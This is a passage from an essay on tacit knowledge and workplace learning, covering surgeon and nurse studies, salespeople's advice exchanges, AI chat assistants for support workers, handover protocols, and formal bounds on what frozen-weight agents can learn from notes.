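Studies of surgeons seem to point the other way. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching junior doctors to do a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. All three surgeons had reputations as outstanding teachers, and the researchers asked them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. The researchers then interviewed the surgeons in detail about the recordings, using a method called *cognitive task analysis*, and turned their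 answers into checklists of the essential steps and decisions.

| Surgeon | Steps where the surgeon said what to do | Steps where the surgeon said how to do it | Decisions mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) found much the same for cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the neck. When three experts taught the procedure, they left out 71 per cent of the clinical knowledge, 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. When they recalled it in an interview, they gave 44 per cent of the steps without prompting and 66 per cent with it.

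The exact percentages depend on the checklists. Sullivan and colleagues found no agreed standard for a colonoscopy, so they built their own from what the same three surgeons said, and only one analyst did the work. A teacher might also skip something that the junior doctor could plainly see. But the omissions are large enough that a company shouldn't assume its best worker can write a complete handover file alone.

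Sullivan and colleagues explain the omissions much as Anderson would, saying that the surgeons lost conscious access to their knowledge as practice made it automatic. This explanation resembles Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell, but the surgeons could state many of the missing steps when interviewers asked better questions.

The chick experiment and the surgical studies are therefore compatible. The novices improved within minutes because somebody had already worked out which feature mattered. That kind of analysis was slow in surgery, where Sullivan and colleagues estimate that theirs took about 30 hours for one procedure.

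The interviews identified some judgments without explaining how to make them. For example, one item on the colonoscopy checklist is to determine how much the surgeon can push without causing harm. A learner who reads it finds out that there is a decision to make, which is useful, but not how much resistance is too much. The chick-sexing instructions also explained how to make the judgment, by describing a cue that novices could see as soon as they knew where to look.

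### When practice makes intuition trustworthy

Practice doesn't always produce good judgment. Daniel Kahneman, who studied the errors of confident experts, and Gary Klein, who studied experienced firefighters and others whose quick decisions often turned out well, tried to settle when each was right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

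- The environment must be regular enough that the cues a person can pick up really do go with what happens next.
- The person must have had enough chance to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

An environment can be regular without being certain. Poker involves luck, but good players can learn which hands tend to win. The cards that predict rain or shine are also regular but uncertain, and people got an answer after every guess. Long-range political forecasters are worse off, because events depend on too much that they can't see and the answers arrive years later. Kahneman and Klein also warn that people can feel just as sure of an intuition when neither condition holds, so confidence is a poor guide to whether an expert has learned anything.

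Some parts of the analyst's work are easier to learn through practice than others. When a number looks wrong, the analyst can check it against the ledger and know within minutes. A report may contain several hundred numbers, so two reports give plenty of practice. But the analyst chooses the lead item only once a month, and the board may never say whether it would have preferred another. After eight weeks the analyst has made that choice only twice, so any improvement in it probably comes more from something the finance chief said, which can be written in a note, than from intuition built up by practice.

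### Whether AI agents resemble amnesic patients

People often compare language models to amnesic patients. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, has likened them to a colleague with anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories. The comparison fits in one respect, since an agent with frozen weights keeps nothing between sessions by itself. But it leaves out that H.M. and H.D. could still learn through practice.

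| | H.D. without notes | Frozen-weight agent without notes | Frozen-weight agent with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a fact next week after hearing it once | Rarely, if at all | No | Yes, if it records, finds and applies the fact |
| Describes last week's work | Only vaguely | No | Yes, from its log |
| Improves from repetition alone | Yes, slowly | No | No, unless the experience leads to a useful note |

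H.D. became more than four times faster at entering cards but could not say much about them. An agent that enters 2,000 cards in separate sessions without notes approaches the last card as it did the first. Any gain it makes within a session disappears when the session ends, whereas H.M. kept his tracing skill for a year. With notes, an agent can apply the rule about the last six digits on its first card. Such an agent is closer to the reverse of an amnesic patient, who keeps much of the ability to gain skills but loses most of the ability to gain facts.

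People with Parkinson's disease may be a closer match for a trained model. In a task where people predicted the weather from cards, some of them failed to learn the odds even though they remembered the training session well. The match is still loose, because a trained model may not need to practise things that a person would.

A skill file written in prose is closer to what psychologists call declarative memory than to procedural memory. The agent has to read it and work out how to apply it every time, which is Anderson's first stage, and repetition never takes the agent to the second. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026) adds that language models have no clear counterpart to the processes that seem to turn people's memories of particular events into general procedures. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does call skill files a form of procedural memory,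 but in a different sense, because they record how to act rather than what happened.

Staying at the first stage may be less of a disadvantage for an agent than for a clerk, since a model can read a page of instructions in moments. But agents sometimes fail to follow a procedure they have just retrieved. Scripts avoid part of this problem. A line of code that takes the last six digits of a serial number works the same way every time, without interpretation, much like a compiled production rule. The difference is that a person or the agent itself has to write the code.

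A script also handles only the cases that its author thought of, and H.D.'s tray was for everything else. On its first day, an agent can read the instruction to set aside odd documents, without the weeks of reminders that H.D. needed, but it still has to recognise that a document is odd.

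## What is lost when experienced workers change employer

Experienced workers who change employer take their memories and practised skills with them, but leave behind the colleagues, equipment and customs they were used to. If they then do worse, some of what made them good probably depended on the old workplace. Unlike laboratory studies, records of pay and performance can show how large that part is in real jobs, but they are less good at showing what it consists of.

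### General and firm-specific human capital

Economists call the knowledge and abilities that make a worker productive *human capital*. In the 1960s, Gary Becker distinguished *general* human capital, which is equally useful at other firms, from *firm-specific* human capital, which is useful only at the current firm. The analyst's ability to write spreadsheet formulas is general, but knowing which colleague updates the subscription spreadsheet is firm-specific. Becker used the distinction to help explain why a firm has little reason to pay for general training, which the worker can take to a rival, but may share the cost of specific training.

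Lazear (2003), in *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, doubted that firm-specific knowledge matters as much as pay records seemed to imply. In many studies, an extra year with the same employer raised pay almost as much as an extra year of work experience in general. Yet the examples economists give of firm-specific knowledge tend to be things like knowing where the restrooms are or whom to ask to get something done.

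Lazear's alternative is that firms need ordinary skills in unusual mixtures. He describes a start-up selling tax software, whose managers need some tax law, some economics and some Java programming. Plenty of firms can use each of these, but few need all three in the same proportions. With two skills, *A* and *B*, the model is

$$y_i = \lambda_i A + (1 - \lambda_i) B$$

where *y* is what the worker can earn at firm *i*, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the firm gives to skill *A*. Suppose the analyst has 8 units of skill at data analysis (*A*) and 2 at presenting results (*B*).

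| Employer | Weight on data analysis | Calculation | Potential earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current company | 0.8 | 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 | 6.8 |
| First offer | 0.3 | 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 | 3.8 |
| Second offer | 0.7 | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 | 6.2 |

Taking the first offer would cost the analyst 3.0, even though the analyst would forget nothing and could still use every skill. The second would cost only 0.6. Lazear therefore predicts that people lose less by moving when they have many employers to choose from.

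The model can produce effects as large as those in the pay records, but only under rather extreme assumptions. In Lazear's simulations, time with one employer mattered about nine-tenths as much as general experience if every firm needed only one of the two skills and workers had a 90 per cent chance of staying. It mattered three-tenths as much when the weights on the skills varied evenly between 0 and 1.

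Pay can also rise with seniority for reasons unrelated to learning, such as schemes that reward people for staying. Records of how well people did their work are better evidence of learning.

### Skilled people in unfamiliar places

Many heart surgeons in Pennsylvania operated at more than one hospital during the same months. A surgeon's training and dexterity were the same at each hospital, so they cannot explain differences in that surgeon's results between hospitals.

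In *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (2003; later version 2006), Huckman and Pisano analysed more than 38,000 coronary bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in 1994 and 1995. In an average quarter, about 30 per cent of the surgeons worked at more than one hospital. They estimated how a patient's chance of dying in hospital varied with the number of bypass operations the surgeon had done at that hospital in the previous quarter, and with the number done elsewhere. They allowed for how ill the patient was and for recent death rates among the surgeon's and the hospital's patients.

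Practice at the same hospital seemed to help. When a surgeon had done about 18 more operations there in the previous quarter, a patient's risk of death was 0.33 percentage points lower, compared with a typical predicted risk of 1.8 per cent. Ten more operations at other hospitals were associated with a difference of only 0.01 points. The second estimate is imprecise, so practice elsewhere may have helped somewhat, but chance alone would rarely produce such a gap between the two estimates.

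But surgeons kept some of their skill at a second hospital. Huckman and Pisano calculate that if a typical surgeon who did 60 per cent of operations at one hospital and 40 per cent at another moved them all to the first, the death rate among the surgeon's patients would fall from 3.0 per cent to about 2.7 per cent. They add that they can't tell whether surgeons and their teams learned to work together or suited each other from the start.

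A later study, *Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience*, followed 71 surgeons through more than 6,500 procedures in the ten years after a new kind of operation was introduced. Surgeons' experience with the new operation did not fully carry over from one hospital to another, and it carried over less than their experience with related operations.

What nurses learn on the job may be specific to their unit rather than to the whole hospital. In *Human Capital and Productivity in a Team Environment*, Bartel, Beaulieu and colleagues (2014) studied 907,993 patients in 151 units of US government hospitals for military veterans. They compared different months in the same unit, as nurses joined, left or went on holiday. They measured how long patients stayed compared with what their diagnosis would predict, since mistakes and delays in care keep people in hospital longer.

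| Change in a unit's registered nurses | Change in patients' length of stay |
|---|---|
| One more year of average experience on the unit | 1.33% shorter |
| One more year of average experience elsewhere in the hospital | No detectable change |
| One more year of average nursing experience overall | No detectable change |
| One more hour of care per patient per day from regular nurses | 3.4% shorter |
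| One more hour of care per patient per day from contract nurses | No detectable change |

Experience on the unit has a small effect, about two hours on an average stay of just under six days. The result for contract nurses is more striking. An outside agency supplies them for anything from a day to 13 weeks, often at short notice and with little or no introduction to the unit. Bartel and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no significant difference between contract and staff nurses in education or previous experience. A contract nurse is therefore somewhat like a frozen-weight agent in its first session at a company, well trained but new to the place. But a nurse on a longer contract can get to know the unit, which an agent can't do without notes.

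The benefit of experience on the unit also kept growing for years. When 10 per cent of nursing hours shifted from nurses in their first year on the unit to nurses in their second, patients' stays were about 0.7 per cent shorter. When those hours shifted to nurses with nine to ten years on the unit, stays were about 2.5 per cent shorter. Nurses don't need nine years to learn plain facts such as where the unit keeps its supplies, so I expect such facts to explain only part of this benefit.

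But nurses who stay that long may also be better at the job than those who leave, and the study controlled for differences between units but not between individual nurses.

### Colleagues and resources

People may do better in their usual workplace because it treats them better. A surgeon who brings in many patients, for example, may get first choice of anaesthetists and nurses. Huckman and Pisano tried to account for this, using each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations as a rough measure of influence. Practice at the hospital was still associated with fewer deaths, but its association was no longer significantly different, statistically, from that of practice elsewhere. Influence may therefore explain part of the result.

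Resources and colleagues also seem to matter for stock analysts at investment banks, who study companies and recommend shares. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, found that star analysts who switched banks did worse immediately and for at least five years. The decline was greatest among those who moved alone or went to a less capable bank. Stars who moved between equally capable banks did worse for only two years, and those who moved to a better bank or brought colleagues showed no significant decline.

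An analyst can presumably learn a new bank's house style and who does what within months, so not knowing these facts can't easily explain a five-year decline. The results for people who moved with colleagues suggest that part of a star's performance depended on a practised team. But a team also brings its contacts and its shared knowledge of the companies it covers, and a bank that hires a whole team may give it more support. The difference between better and worse banks suggests that some of the decline had causes other than lost knowledge. In *Chasing Stars*, which draws on more than 200 interviews, Groysberg also attributes much of the stars' earlier success to their old firms' resources and networks, as well as to their colleagues.

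The nursing records suggest that a departure can also affect how well the remaining nurses work together. When an experienced nurse left a unit and nobody new arrived, patients stayed about 0.75 per cent longer, beyond the effect of the fall in average experience. A new arrival with no departure had a similar effect. The estimate for departures is only weakly significant, but it fits the idea that nurses who have worked together for a long time coordinate better.

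### Who chooses to move

People don't change jobs at random, and this can distort the results in either direction. Analysts whose careers are already faltering may be the most likely to leave, which would make moving look more harmful than it is. Stars who know they depend on their colleagues may stay, which would hide some of the largest losses. Groysberg, Nanda and Prats found in *Does Individual Performance Affect Entrepreneurial Mobility?* that stars were less likely than other analysts to move to another firm, so those who did move may well have been unusual.

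Stars also tend to do less well after a top year even if they don't change employer, because someone who reached the top partly through luck will probably be less lucky the next year. A fall after a move is therefore little evidence that the move hurt their performance, unless similar stars who stayed did better.

The surgeon study avoids some of these problems by comparing the same people at different hospitals in the same period. But a surgeon who gets good results at one hospital may choose to operate there more often. Using the previous quarter's operations reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a good match between surgeon and hospital may last for years.

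Bartel and colleagues have the best evidence that selective moving did not cause their result. Nurses were no more likely to leave a unit after a month in which patients stayed unusually long. The effect of experience was also similar in August, December and January, when many staffing changes come from holidays. These checks concern month-to-month changes, so they do little to explain why some nurses stay for a decade.

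### What newcomers say they learn

Years of service are only a rough measure of what someone has learned. Chao, O'Leary-Kelly and colleagues (1994), in *Organizational Socialization Its Content and Consequences*, asked 594 full-time professionals about it more directly. *Organizational socialization* is the process of learning how to be a member of an organisation, and the answers supported a division into six areas:

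- how to do the job well
- the people
- the organisation's politics
- its language, such as jargon and abbreviations
- its goals and values
- its history

Patterns of answers in all six areas differed significantly between people who had stayed in their jobs, those who had changed jobs within an organisation and those who had changed employer. The six areas also accounted for more of the differences in career outcomes than length of service did.

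Most of this list looks like acquired context. A glossary can define the jargon, and a few pages can cover the history. Someone could also write notes on office politics, though few people would want to record whose proposals the finance chief usually blocks.

Doing the job well is harder to classify. *Measurement of newcomer socialization* (Haueter, Macan and Winter, 2003) criticises the questionnaire for mixing knowledge of a job with success at it. One item asks whether people understand all their duties, which they might learn from a job description, while another asks whether they have learned to do the job efficiently. Both questionnaires also rely on self-reports, so they may miss what workers have learned without noticing.

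### Why specific knowledge need not be hard to write down

Workers who change employer can lose some skill as well as context, and can take some context with them, because whether knowledge is specific to a workplace doesn't determine whether it can be written down.

| | Easy to write down | Hard to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Useful mainly in one workplace | What this company counts as an active customer | How one surgical team coordinates with hardly a word |
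| Useful in many workplaces | The rules for a common tax | How to cut hair well |

Acquired context belongs in the top left cell. Much acquired skill belongs on the right, in either row. For example, MIT Sloan Management Review's *When 'Stars' Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* points out that hair stylists can take their expertise and their devoted customers with them when they move. Their skill is general, but a new stylist can't learn it from a manual.

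The surgeon and nurse studies suggest that some valuable knowledge is specific to a workplace, but they don't show whether it can be written down or needs practice. Surgeons who operate often at one hospital may learn to anticipate a particular anaesthetist, which probably takes practice. They may also learn which equipment the hospital uses and how it prepares patients, which a short guide could explain. Either kind of knowledge would appear in the records as better results at that hospital. Similarly, contract nurses might have lacked written information about the unit's procedures, or they might have lacked working relationships with its staff.

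Notes would not reduce the loss in Lazear's model. The analyst who takes the first offer needs a job that makes more use of data analysis, or time to get better at presenting.

A hospital could run its own version of the handover test to find out how much notes would help. It would give half of its contract nurses a good written guide to the unit and compare how long the two groups' patients stay. None of these studies tried anything like this, but researchers have run experiments in other workplaces in which experienced workers pass on what they know.

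## Workplace experiments that pass on experienced workers' knowledge

If experienced workers are better mainly because they know things they could explain but haven't, their colleagues should improve soon after hearing those things. Researchers have tested this in a sales call centre, a technical support service and hospital wards, and in each place workers did better once they got the right information. But all these workers had already trained for the job, and the best sellers in the call centre probably kept much of their lead.

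### Advice between salespeople

*Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment at a company whose salespeople answer calls from people who want television, phone or internet service. Calls go at random to whoever is free, so over time nobody gets easier customers than anyone else. Yet a seller at the 75th percentile brought in about 48 per cent more revenue per call than one at the 25th. The spread was just as wide among sellers who had worked there longer, so the weaker ones had not caught up with the best through time in the job.

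In the summer of 2017 the researchers gave each of 653 salespeople a randomly chosen partner for four weeks, and the company displayed every pair's joint results. One group of pairs got nothing more. A second group could win prizes worth about $50 for raising their joint revenue per call. A third group had structured meetings. Each seller in this group filled in a worksheet about that week's calls, such as the most difficult one and how it could have gone better, then asked the partner the same questions and wrote down the partner's advice. Pairs that handed in their worksheets got a free lunch together and more questions to discuss. A fourth group had both the meetings and the prizes.

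| What pairs got besides a partner | Revenue per call during the four weeks, compared with controls | Revenue per call 20 weeks later, compared with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes | 13% higher | No detectable difference |
| Structured meetings | 24% higher | 18–21% higher |
| Meetings and prizes | About the same as meetings alone | 18–21% higher |

These figures come from the working paper. In the journal version, Sandvik and colleagues describe the gain from meetings as "exceeding 15%" and lasting at least 20 weeks. Sellers who only had a partner and saw their joint results on a screen did no better than sellers in an office 600 miles away who knew nothing about the experiment.

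The prizes seem to have made people try harder, since sales fell back to the control level as soon as the prizes stopped. The lunches and worksheets stopped at the same time, but sellers who had attended meetings kept about 80 per cent of their gain. We would expect this if they had learned something, such as a better way to quote a price, because they could keep using it after the lunches ended.

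Weaker sellers gained most from meetings with a partner whose earlier sales were above the median. Among pairs offered prizes but no meetings, a strong partner made no detectable difference. This suggests that the meetings helped by passing on knowledge. If they had worked by raising morale or making people think about their own calls, a weak partner should have been about as useful as a strong one.

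The worksheets give some idea of what partners told each other. About four-fifths of those that recorded advice contained something a seller could use on a call:

- quote one price that includes the add-ons, instead of listing each item
- wait until callers have said what they need before offering a discount
- keep a list of questions open on the computer and type in the answers

The rest mostly contained encouragement such as "stay positive". Sellers who wrote down usable advice had larger lasting gains than those who wrote down only encouragement, although the researchers did not control what partners said.

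The advice was not hard to put into words, and sellers knew whom to ask. In a survey, 93 per cent could name three of the top sellers in their division and office. But many seem to have found it awkward to ask. One woman said she would "never have had the courage" to ask the colleague who became her partner. Collins calls this kind of unshared knowledge relational tacit knowledge, though to outsiders it looked like a talent for selling.

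The company's managers thought that partners kept asking each other questions after the four weeks ended. Some of the lasting gain may therefore have come from having someone to ask, which would make it harder to replace such conversations with a file.

The same team later tested mentoring for newly hired salespeople. Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2022), in *Treatment and Selection Effects of Formal Workplace Mentorship Programs*, report that new hires randomly assigned a mentor brought in 18 per cent more revenue in their first six months. In another part of the experiment, new hires could choose whether to enter the draw for a mentor, and among those who entered, having a mentor made a negligible difference. According to the published article, *Should Human Capital Development Programs be Mandatory or Voluntary?*, the least productive workers gain most from a mentor but don't take part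 when the programme is voluntary.

### Suggestions learned from successful chats

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied software that gave advice during the work, which a partner can do only now and then. Their data cover 5,172 people who answered technical questions by text chat for a company that sells business software. The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early large language model. Its developers had trained it further on the company's past chats, labelled by outcome, and had given extra weight to those of top performers, so nobody had to write down what the top performers did differently. During a chat, it suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents, and the support worker could use, edit or ignore what it offered.

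The company introduced the assistant in stages, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Every worker first needed a training session, and only two people gave them, so members of the same team got access in different months. The researchers could therefore compare how a worker's output changed on getting access with how output changed among colleagues who had no access at the time. Their basic equation is

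$$y_{it} = \delta_t + \alpha_i + \beta\,AI_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here *y* is the number of problems that worker *i* resolves per hour in month *t*. δ covers anything that affects everyone that month, such as tax season. α is the worker's usual level, *X* is time in the job, and ε is whatever remains. *AI* is 1 if the worker has the assistant and 0 if not, so β is the estimated effect of having it. The estimate was 0.30 extra problems an hour, a rise of 15 per cent.

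Managers chose who went first, so this was not a true experiment. An earlier pilot chose about half of some 50 workers at random and gave similar results, but the researchers had no record of which workers were in the control group, so they had to compare the chosen workers with all the others.

The least skilled fifth of workers resolved 36 per cent more problems an hour. The most skilled fifth showed no significant gain, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant passed on the best workers' practices, which those workers already knew. Weaker workers' messages became somewhat more like those of stronger ones, which fits this explanation, though changes in what customers asked about could also affect the wording.

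The figures for new hires suggest that both the right words and practice mattered. People with and without the assistant started at about 1.8 resolved problems an hour. Those with it reached 2.5 after two months, while those without it took eight to ten, so the suggestions seem to have replaced at least six months of ordinary experience. But newcomers with the assistant still needed those two months, and if they had lacked only the right words, they should have started well ahead. They may have spent the time practising, learning the product or finding out when to trust the suggestions.

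The assistant also had an advantage over a handover file because it selected which remark to show and when. Ryle's poor chess player couldn't think of the right maxim in time, and the software did much of that recall for the workers. It saved the most time, about 14 per cent, on moderately uncommon problems, which individual workers had seldom met, compared with about 10 per cent on the most common ones. Some of the answers were already in the company's documents, so part of the software's benefit came from finding them. A manual with the same contents might therefore have helped much less.

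A larger experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba supports some of these findings. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with the company to give randomly chosen customer service workers an assistant that diagnosed problems and proposed solutions. They finished chats sooner and got better ratings, and the weakest workers gained most. But customers were no less likely to come back with the same problem within three days, so there is no sign that the assistant made anyone better at solving the underlying problems. Among the top fifth of workers, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose, possibly because using the tool interrupted the way they handled several chats at once. The assistant again narrowed the gap in ratings between workers, but partly by lowering the ratings of the best ones.

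### When the assistant stopped working

A worker who does better with a software assistant may have learned from it or may only be following its suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could test this because the assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours. They compared the length of workers' chats during the larger failures with that of the same workers' chats before they had the assistant.

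Overall, when the assistant failed, workers' chats were about 15 to 25 per cent shorter than before it arrived. Workers who had used it for three months were faster during failures than they had been before, while those who had used it for only a month were not much faster. The improvement appeared among workers who had followed many of its suggestions from the start but not among those who had ignored most of them, which is evidence against the idea that everyone had simply become quicker with time.

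The estimates are rough, because failures were rare. They cover only the length of chats, and a shorter chat may not be a better one. The time saved was, if anything, larger during failures than the 10 to 15 per cent saved when the assistant was working. Learning alone can't easily explain that, so the chats during failures may have been easier. People who choose to follow advice may also be quicker learners. The pattern over time still makes it likely that some workers had learned something they could use unaided, but it isn't clear whether they had learned facts about the product or a better way of questioning customers.

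A frozen-weight agent that lost access to its notes would be like a support worker who had only been reading out prompts.

Short experiments outside the workplace have mostly had worse results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers tested 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading comprehension. Those who had AI help and then lost it did worse and gave up more often than those who never had it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, and that those who put more effort into solving puzzles themselves improved more. Participants chose whether to ask, so people who were learning less may have asked more. By contrast, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that some of the benefit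 carried over, with no sign of harm, but the follow-up questions came immediately afterwards and were about the same problem.

The support workers may have learned because they still had to practise, unlike someone who is given the answer to a puzzle and has little left to do. They used the assistant for months, ran the conversations themselves and could see how customers reacted to each suggestion.

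### Handing over patients

Hospital doctors going off shift tell the next doctor about each patient. What they pass on is almost entirely context, since the incoming doctor already knows medicine and mainly lacks the facts about these patients. I-PASS, a standard format for this handover, stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness (with plans for what might go wrong) and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back.

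Starmer, Spector and colleagues introduced the handoff program to doctors in specialist training on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014). They counted errors in 10,740 admissions during the six months before the change and the six months after it.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
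| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm that doctors could have prevented | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Errors with medication | 12.0 | 11.1 (not a significant change) |
| Harm that doctors could not have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 (not a significant change) |

Handovers took hardly any longer, at 2.5 minutes per patient instead of 2.4. Diagnostic errors fell, and if better handovers prevented some of them, doctors who had made such errors before may have lacked information rather than ability, even though a wrong diagnosis looks like a failure of judgment.

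The study had no comparison hospitals without the new format, so other changes could have contributed to the improvement. Harm unrelated to mistakes stayed about the same, as expected if the handovers were responsible. But errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, even though handovers became more complete at all nine.

The programme also included a two-hour workshop, an hour of role play and feedback from senior doctors who watched real handovers. Doctors receiving a handover could use the facts at once, but those giving one had to practise choosing what to say.

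Later studies suggest that communication improves, but the benefit to patients is less clear. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, report that harm from poor handovers fell by 47 per cent across 32 hospitals. The figure is based on doctors' own reports, and several of the researchers own shares in a company that teaches the method, although statisticians with no link to the company did the analysis. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found that handovers were still better after 18 months but that outcomes such as readmissions had not changed significantly. A small audit in Sudan, *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* (2026), also recorded more complete handovers.

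### What the listeners already knew

The salespeople had two weeks of classes and up to four weeks of supervised calls, and had to reach a revenue target before joining a permanent team. The support workers had weekly coaching from a manager, and the doctors had medical degrees. Advice such as "Wait before offering a discount" is useful to someone who can already hold a sales conversation and tell when a caller has finished explaining. These experiments therefore measure what advice adds to training, but can't show how well it would work in place of training.

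The call-centre experiment gives the best estimate of how much of the gap between workers remained. Before it began, the stronger half of sellers in the meeting groups brought in $26.43 more per call than the weaker half. Weaker sellers who met with a strong partner went on to close 82 per cent of that gap, measured against the stronger sellers' earlier revenue. But strong sellers also improved when they met with each other. Sandvik and colleagues calculate that if everyone had a turn with a strong partner, the gap would shrink to $12.57, a little under half its original size.

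Some of that remaining gap probably comes from differences in natural ability or in skill that the weaker sellers would need practice to gain. But four weeks of meetings can't have covered everything the best sellers could have said, especially since experts tend to leave out much of what they do when they explain their work. More conversations might have narrowed the gap.

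## Formal arguments about what a model with fixed weights can learn from notes

Advice helped the salespeople partly because they could already hold a sales conversation. Similarly, how much a note helps an agent depends on what the model can do with it. Several researchers have tried to make this dependence exact. Their proofs show which abilities matter, but can't be used to measure how good today's models are.

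### How behaviour changes while the weights stay fixed

In the formula from *Memento-Skills*, an agent retrieves one stored item *c* and then acts. Its chance of taking action *a* in situation *s* is the average of the model's fixed responses *p* to the items in its memory *M_t*, weighted by the chance *R* of retrieving each one:

$$P(a \mid s, M_t) = \sum_{c \in M_t} R(c \mid s, M_t)\; p(a \mid s, c)$$

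Suppose a draft report contains a regional margin, which an agent can check against the ledger. In week one the agent's memory holds only the style sheet, and the agent checks the margin 20 per cent of the time. In week three somebody adds a note that the finance chief distrusts the figure.

| Item in memory | Chance of retrieval | Chance of checking after reading it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
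| Style sheet | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Note about the finance chief | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Whole agent | 1.0 | | 0.69 |

The agent now checks the margin 69 per cent of the time, although the model is the same. Perfect retrieval would raise this only to 90 per cent, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest entry. Getting past 90 per cent takes a better item, such as a script that makes the check. The agent can never do better than the model does with the best item anyone could write, so if no text would get the model to choose the right lead for the report, a bigger memory won't help.

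Wang (2025), in *Memento 2*, works out how close such an agent can come to the best possible behaviour. In simplified symbols, the result is

$$D \le \varepsilon(r) + \delta$$

*D* measures how much the agent's action probabilities differ from the best ones, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). *r* is the distance between the current situation and the most similar stored case. ε(*r*) is the largest error the model makes when it reads a case that close, and δ is the chance that the software fails to retrieve one. If ε is 0.10 and δ is 0.05, *D* is at most 0.15. As the memory stores more cases, *r* shrinks, and if retrieval errors also disappear, the agent approaches the best behaviour without any training.

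This assumes that ε falls to zero as *r* does, meaning that the model acts almost perfectly once it has an almost identical case to read. That seems reasonable for applying a definition, but less so for a judgment that the model gets wrong even with a good precedent.

The number of cases needed can also become impractical. If situations vary in ten independent ways, halving *r* takes roughly 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many cases. Wang therefore stresses the model's "radius of competence", the distance over which it can still adapt an old case correctly. Small errors also add up over a long task, so Wang's bound on the total loss is informative only if *D* is below about 0.1 for a ten-step task, or 0.01 for a hundred-step task.

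### The generalization gap

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* argues that an agent that only adds to its notes remains a novice, however well the notes are organised. The paper cites a 1981 study by Michelene Chi and colleagues, in which physics novices grouped problems by surface features such as inclined planes, while experts grouped them by principles such as conservation of energy. On this view, expertise comes from reorganising knowledge, which requires a lasting change in the learner.

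The paper's main theorem concerns new combinations of familiar things. Suppose the company uses 40 kinds of accounting adjustment, such as refunds and currency corrections, and some rule determines the combined effect of any two. There are *N* = 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. Suppose the agent has stored worked examples of *n* of them. The proof goes as follows.

1. If the agent has stored a pair, it looks up the answer and gets it right.
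2. If it hasn't, the model reads some stored examples and tries to work out the answer. Assume that its accuracy on these pairs is never above α, which is less than 1.
3. The agent's overall accuracy is therefore at most *n*/*N* + (1 − *n*/*N*)α.
4. To reach a target accuracy *T* that is higher than α, it needs at least this many stored examples:

$$n \ge \frac{T-\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,N$$

5. A suitable learner that can change its weights needs a number of examples that depends on how complicated the rule is, and not on the number of pairs. This follows from a standard result in statistics, provided the rule belongs to the family of rules the learner can represent.

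With 80 kinds of adjustment there would be 3,160 pairs, so the agent that relies on notes would need about four times as many examples. The other learner may need no more than before if the rule is equally simple.

For a target of 95 per cent and 780 pairs, the minimum depends on α:

| Model's best accuracy on pairs it hasn't stored (α) | Stored pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 732 |
| 60% | 683 |
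| 90% | 390 |
| 95% | No minimum |

The proof is valid, but its practical importance depends almost entirely on step 2. The paper acknowledges this and says that researchers must measure α for each kind of work. An earlier version claimed to show that α must stay well below 1 for a broad class of rules. The revised version withdraws that claim because a model might fail to identify the exact rule but still predict nearly every answer correctly.

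### Storing a rule instead of past cases

If one note states how any two adjustments combine, and the model can apply it, that note covers all 780 pairs. A working program does the same with less risk of error. In either case α is close to 1 and the theorem sets no minimum. The paper concedes that rules and programs in the context window "can generalize perfectly". Its remaining argument is that the agent loses the ability when it loses the note. This is true, but an employer would rarely take an agent's notes away. The argument matters more when retrieval fails or when nobody has managed to write the rule.

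In the paper's example, two numbers *a* and *b* combine to give the remainder when *ab* + *c* is divided by a prime number, and *c* is unknown. If the prime is 97, and 5 and 7 combine to give 42, then *c* must be 7, so a learner that knows the form of the rule needs only one example. But an agent with frozen weights that knows the form can also subtract 35 from 42 to find *c*, save it and write a line of code that applies the rule. The example compares a learner that knows the form with a model that has only past cases and no calculator. It doesn't show that further training would lead a language model to the rule after one example.

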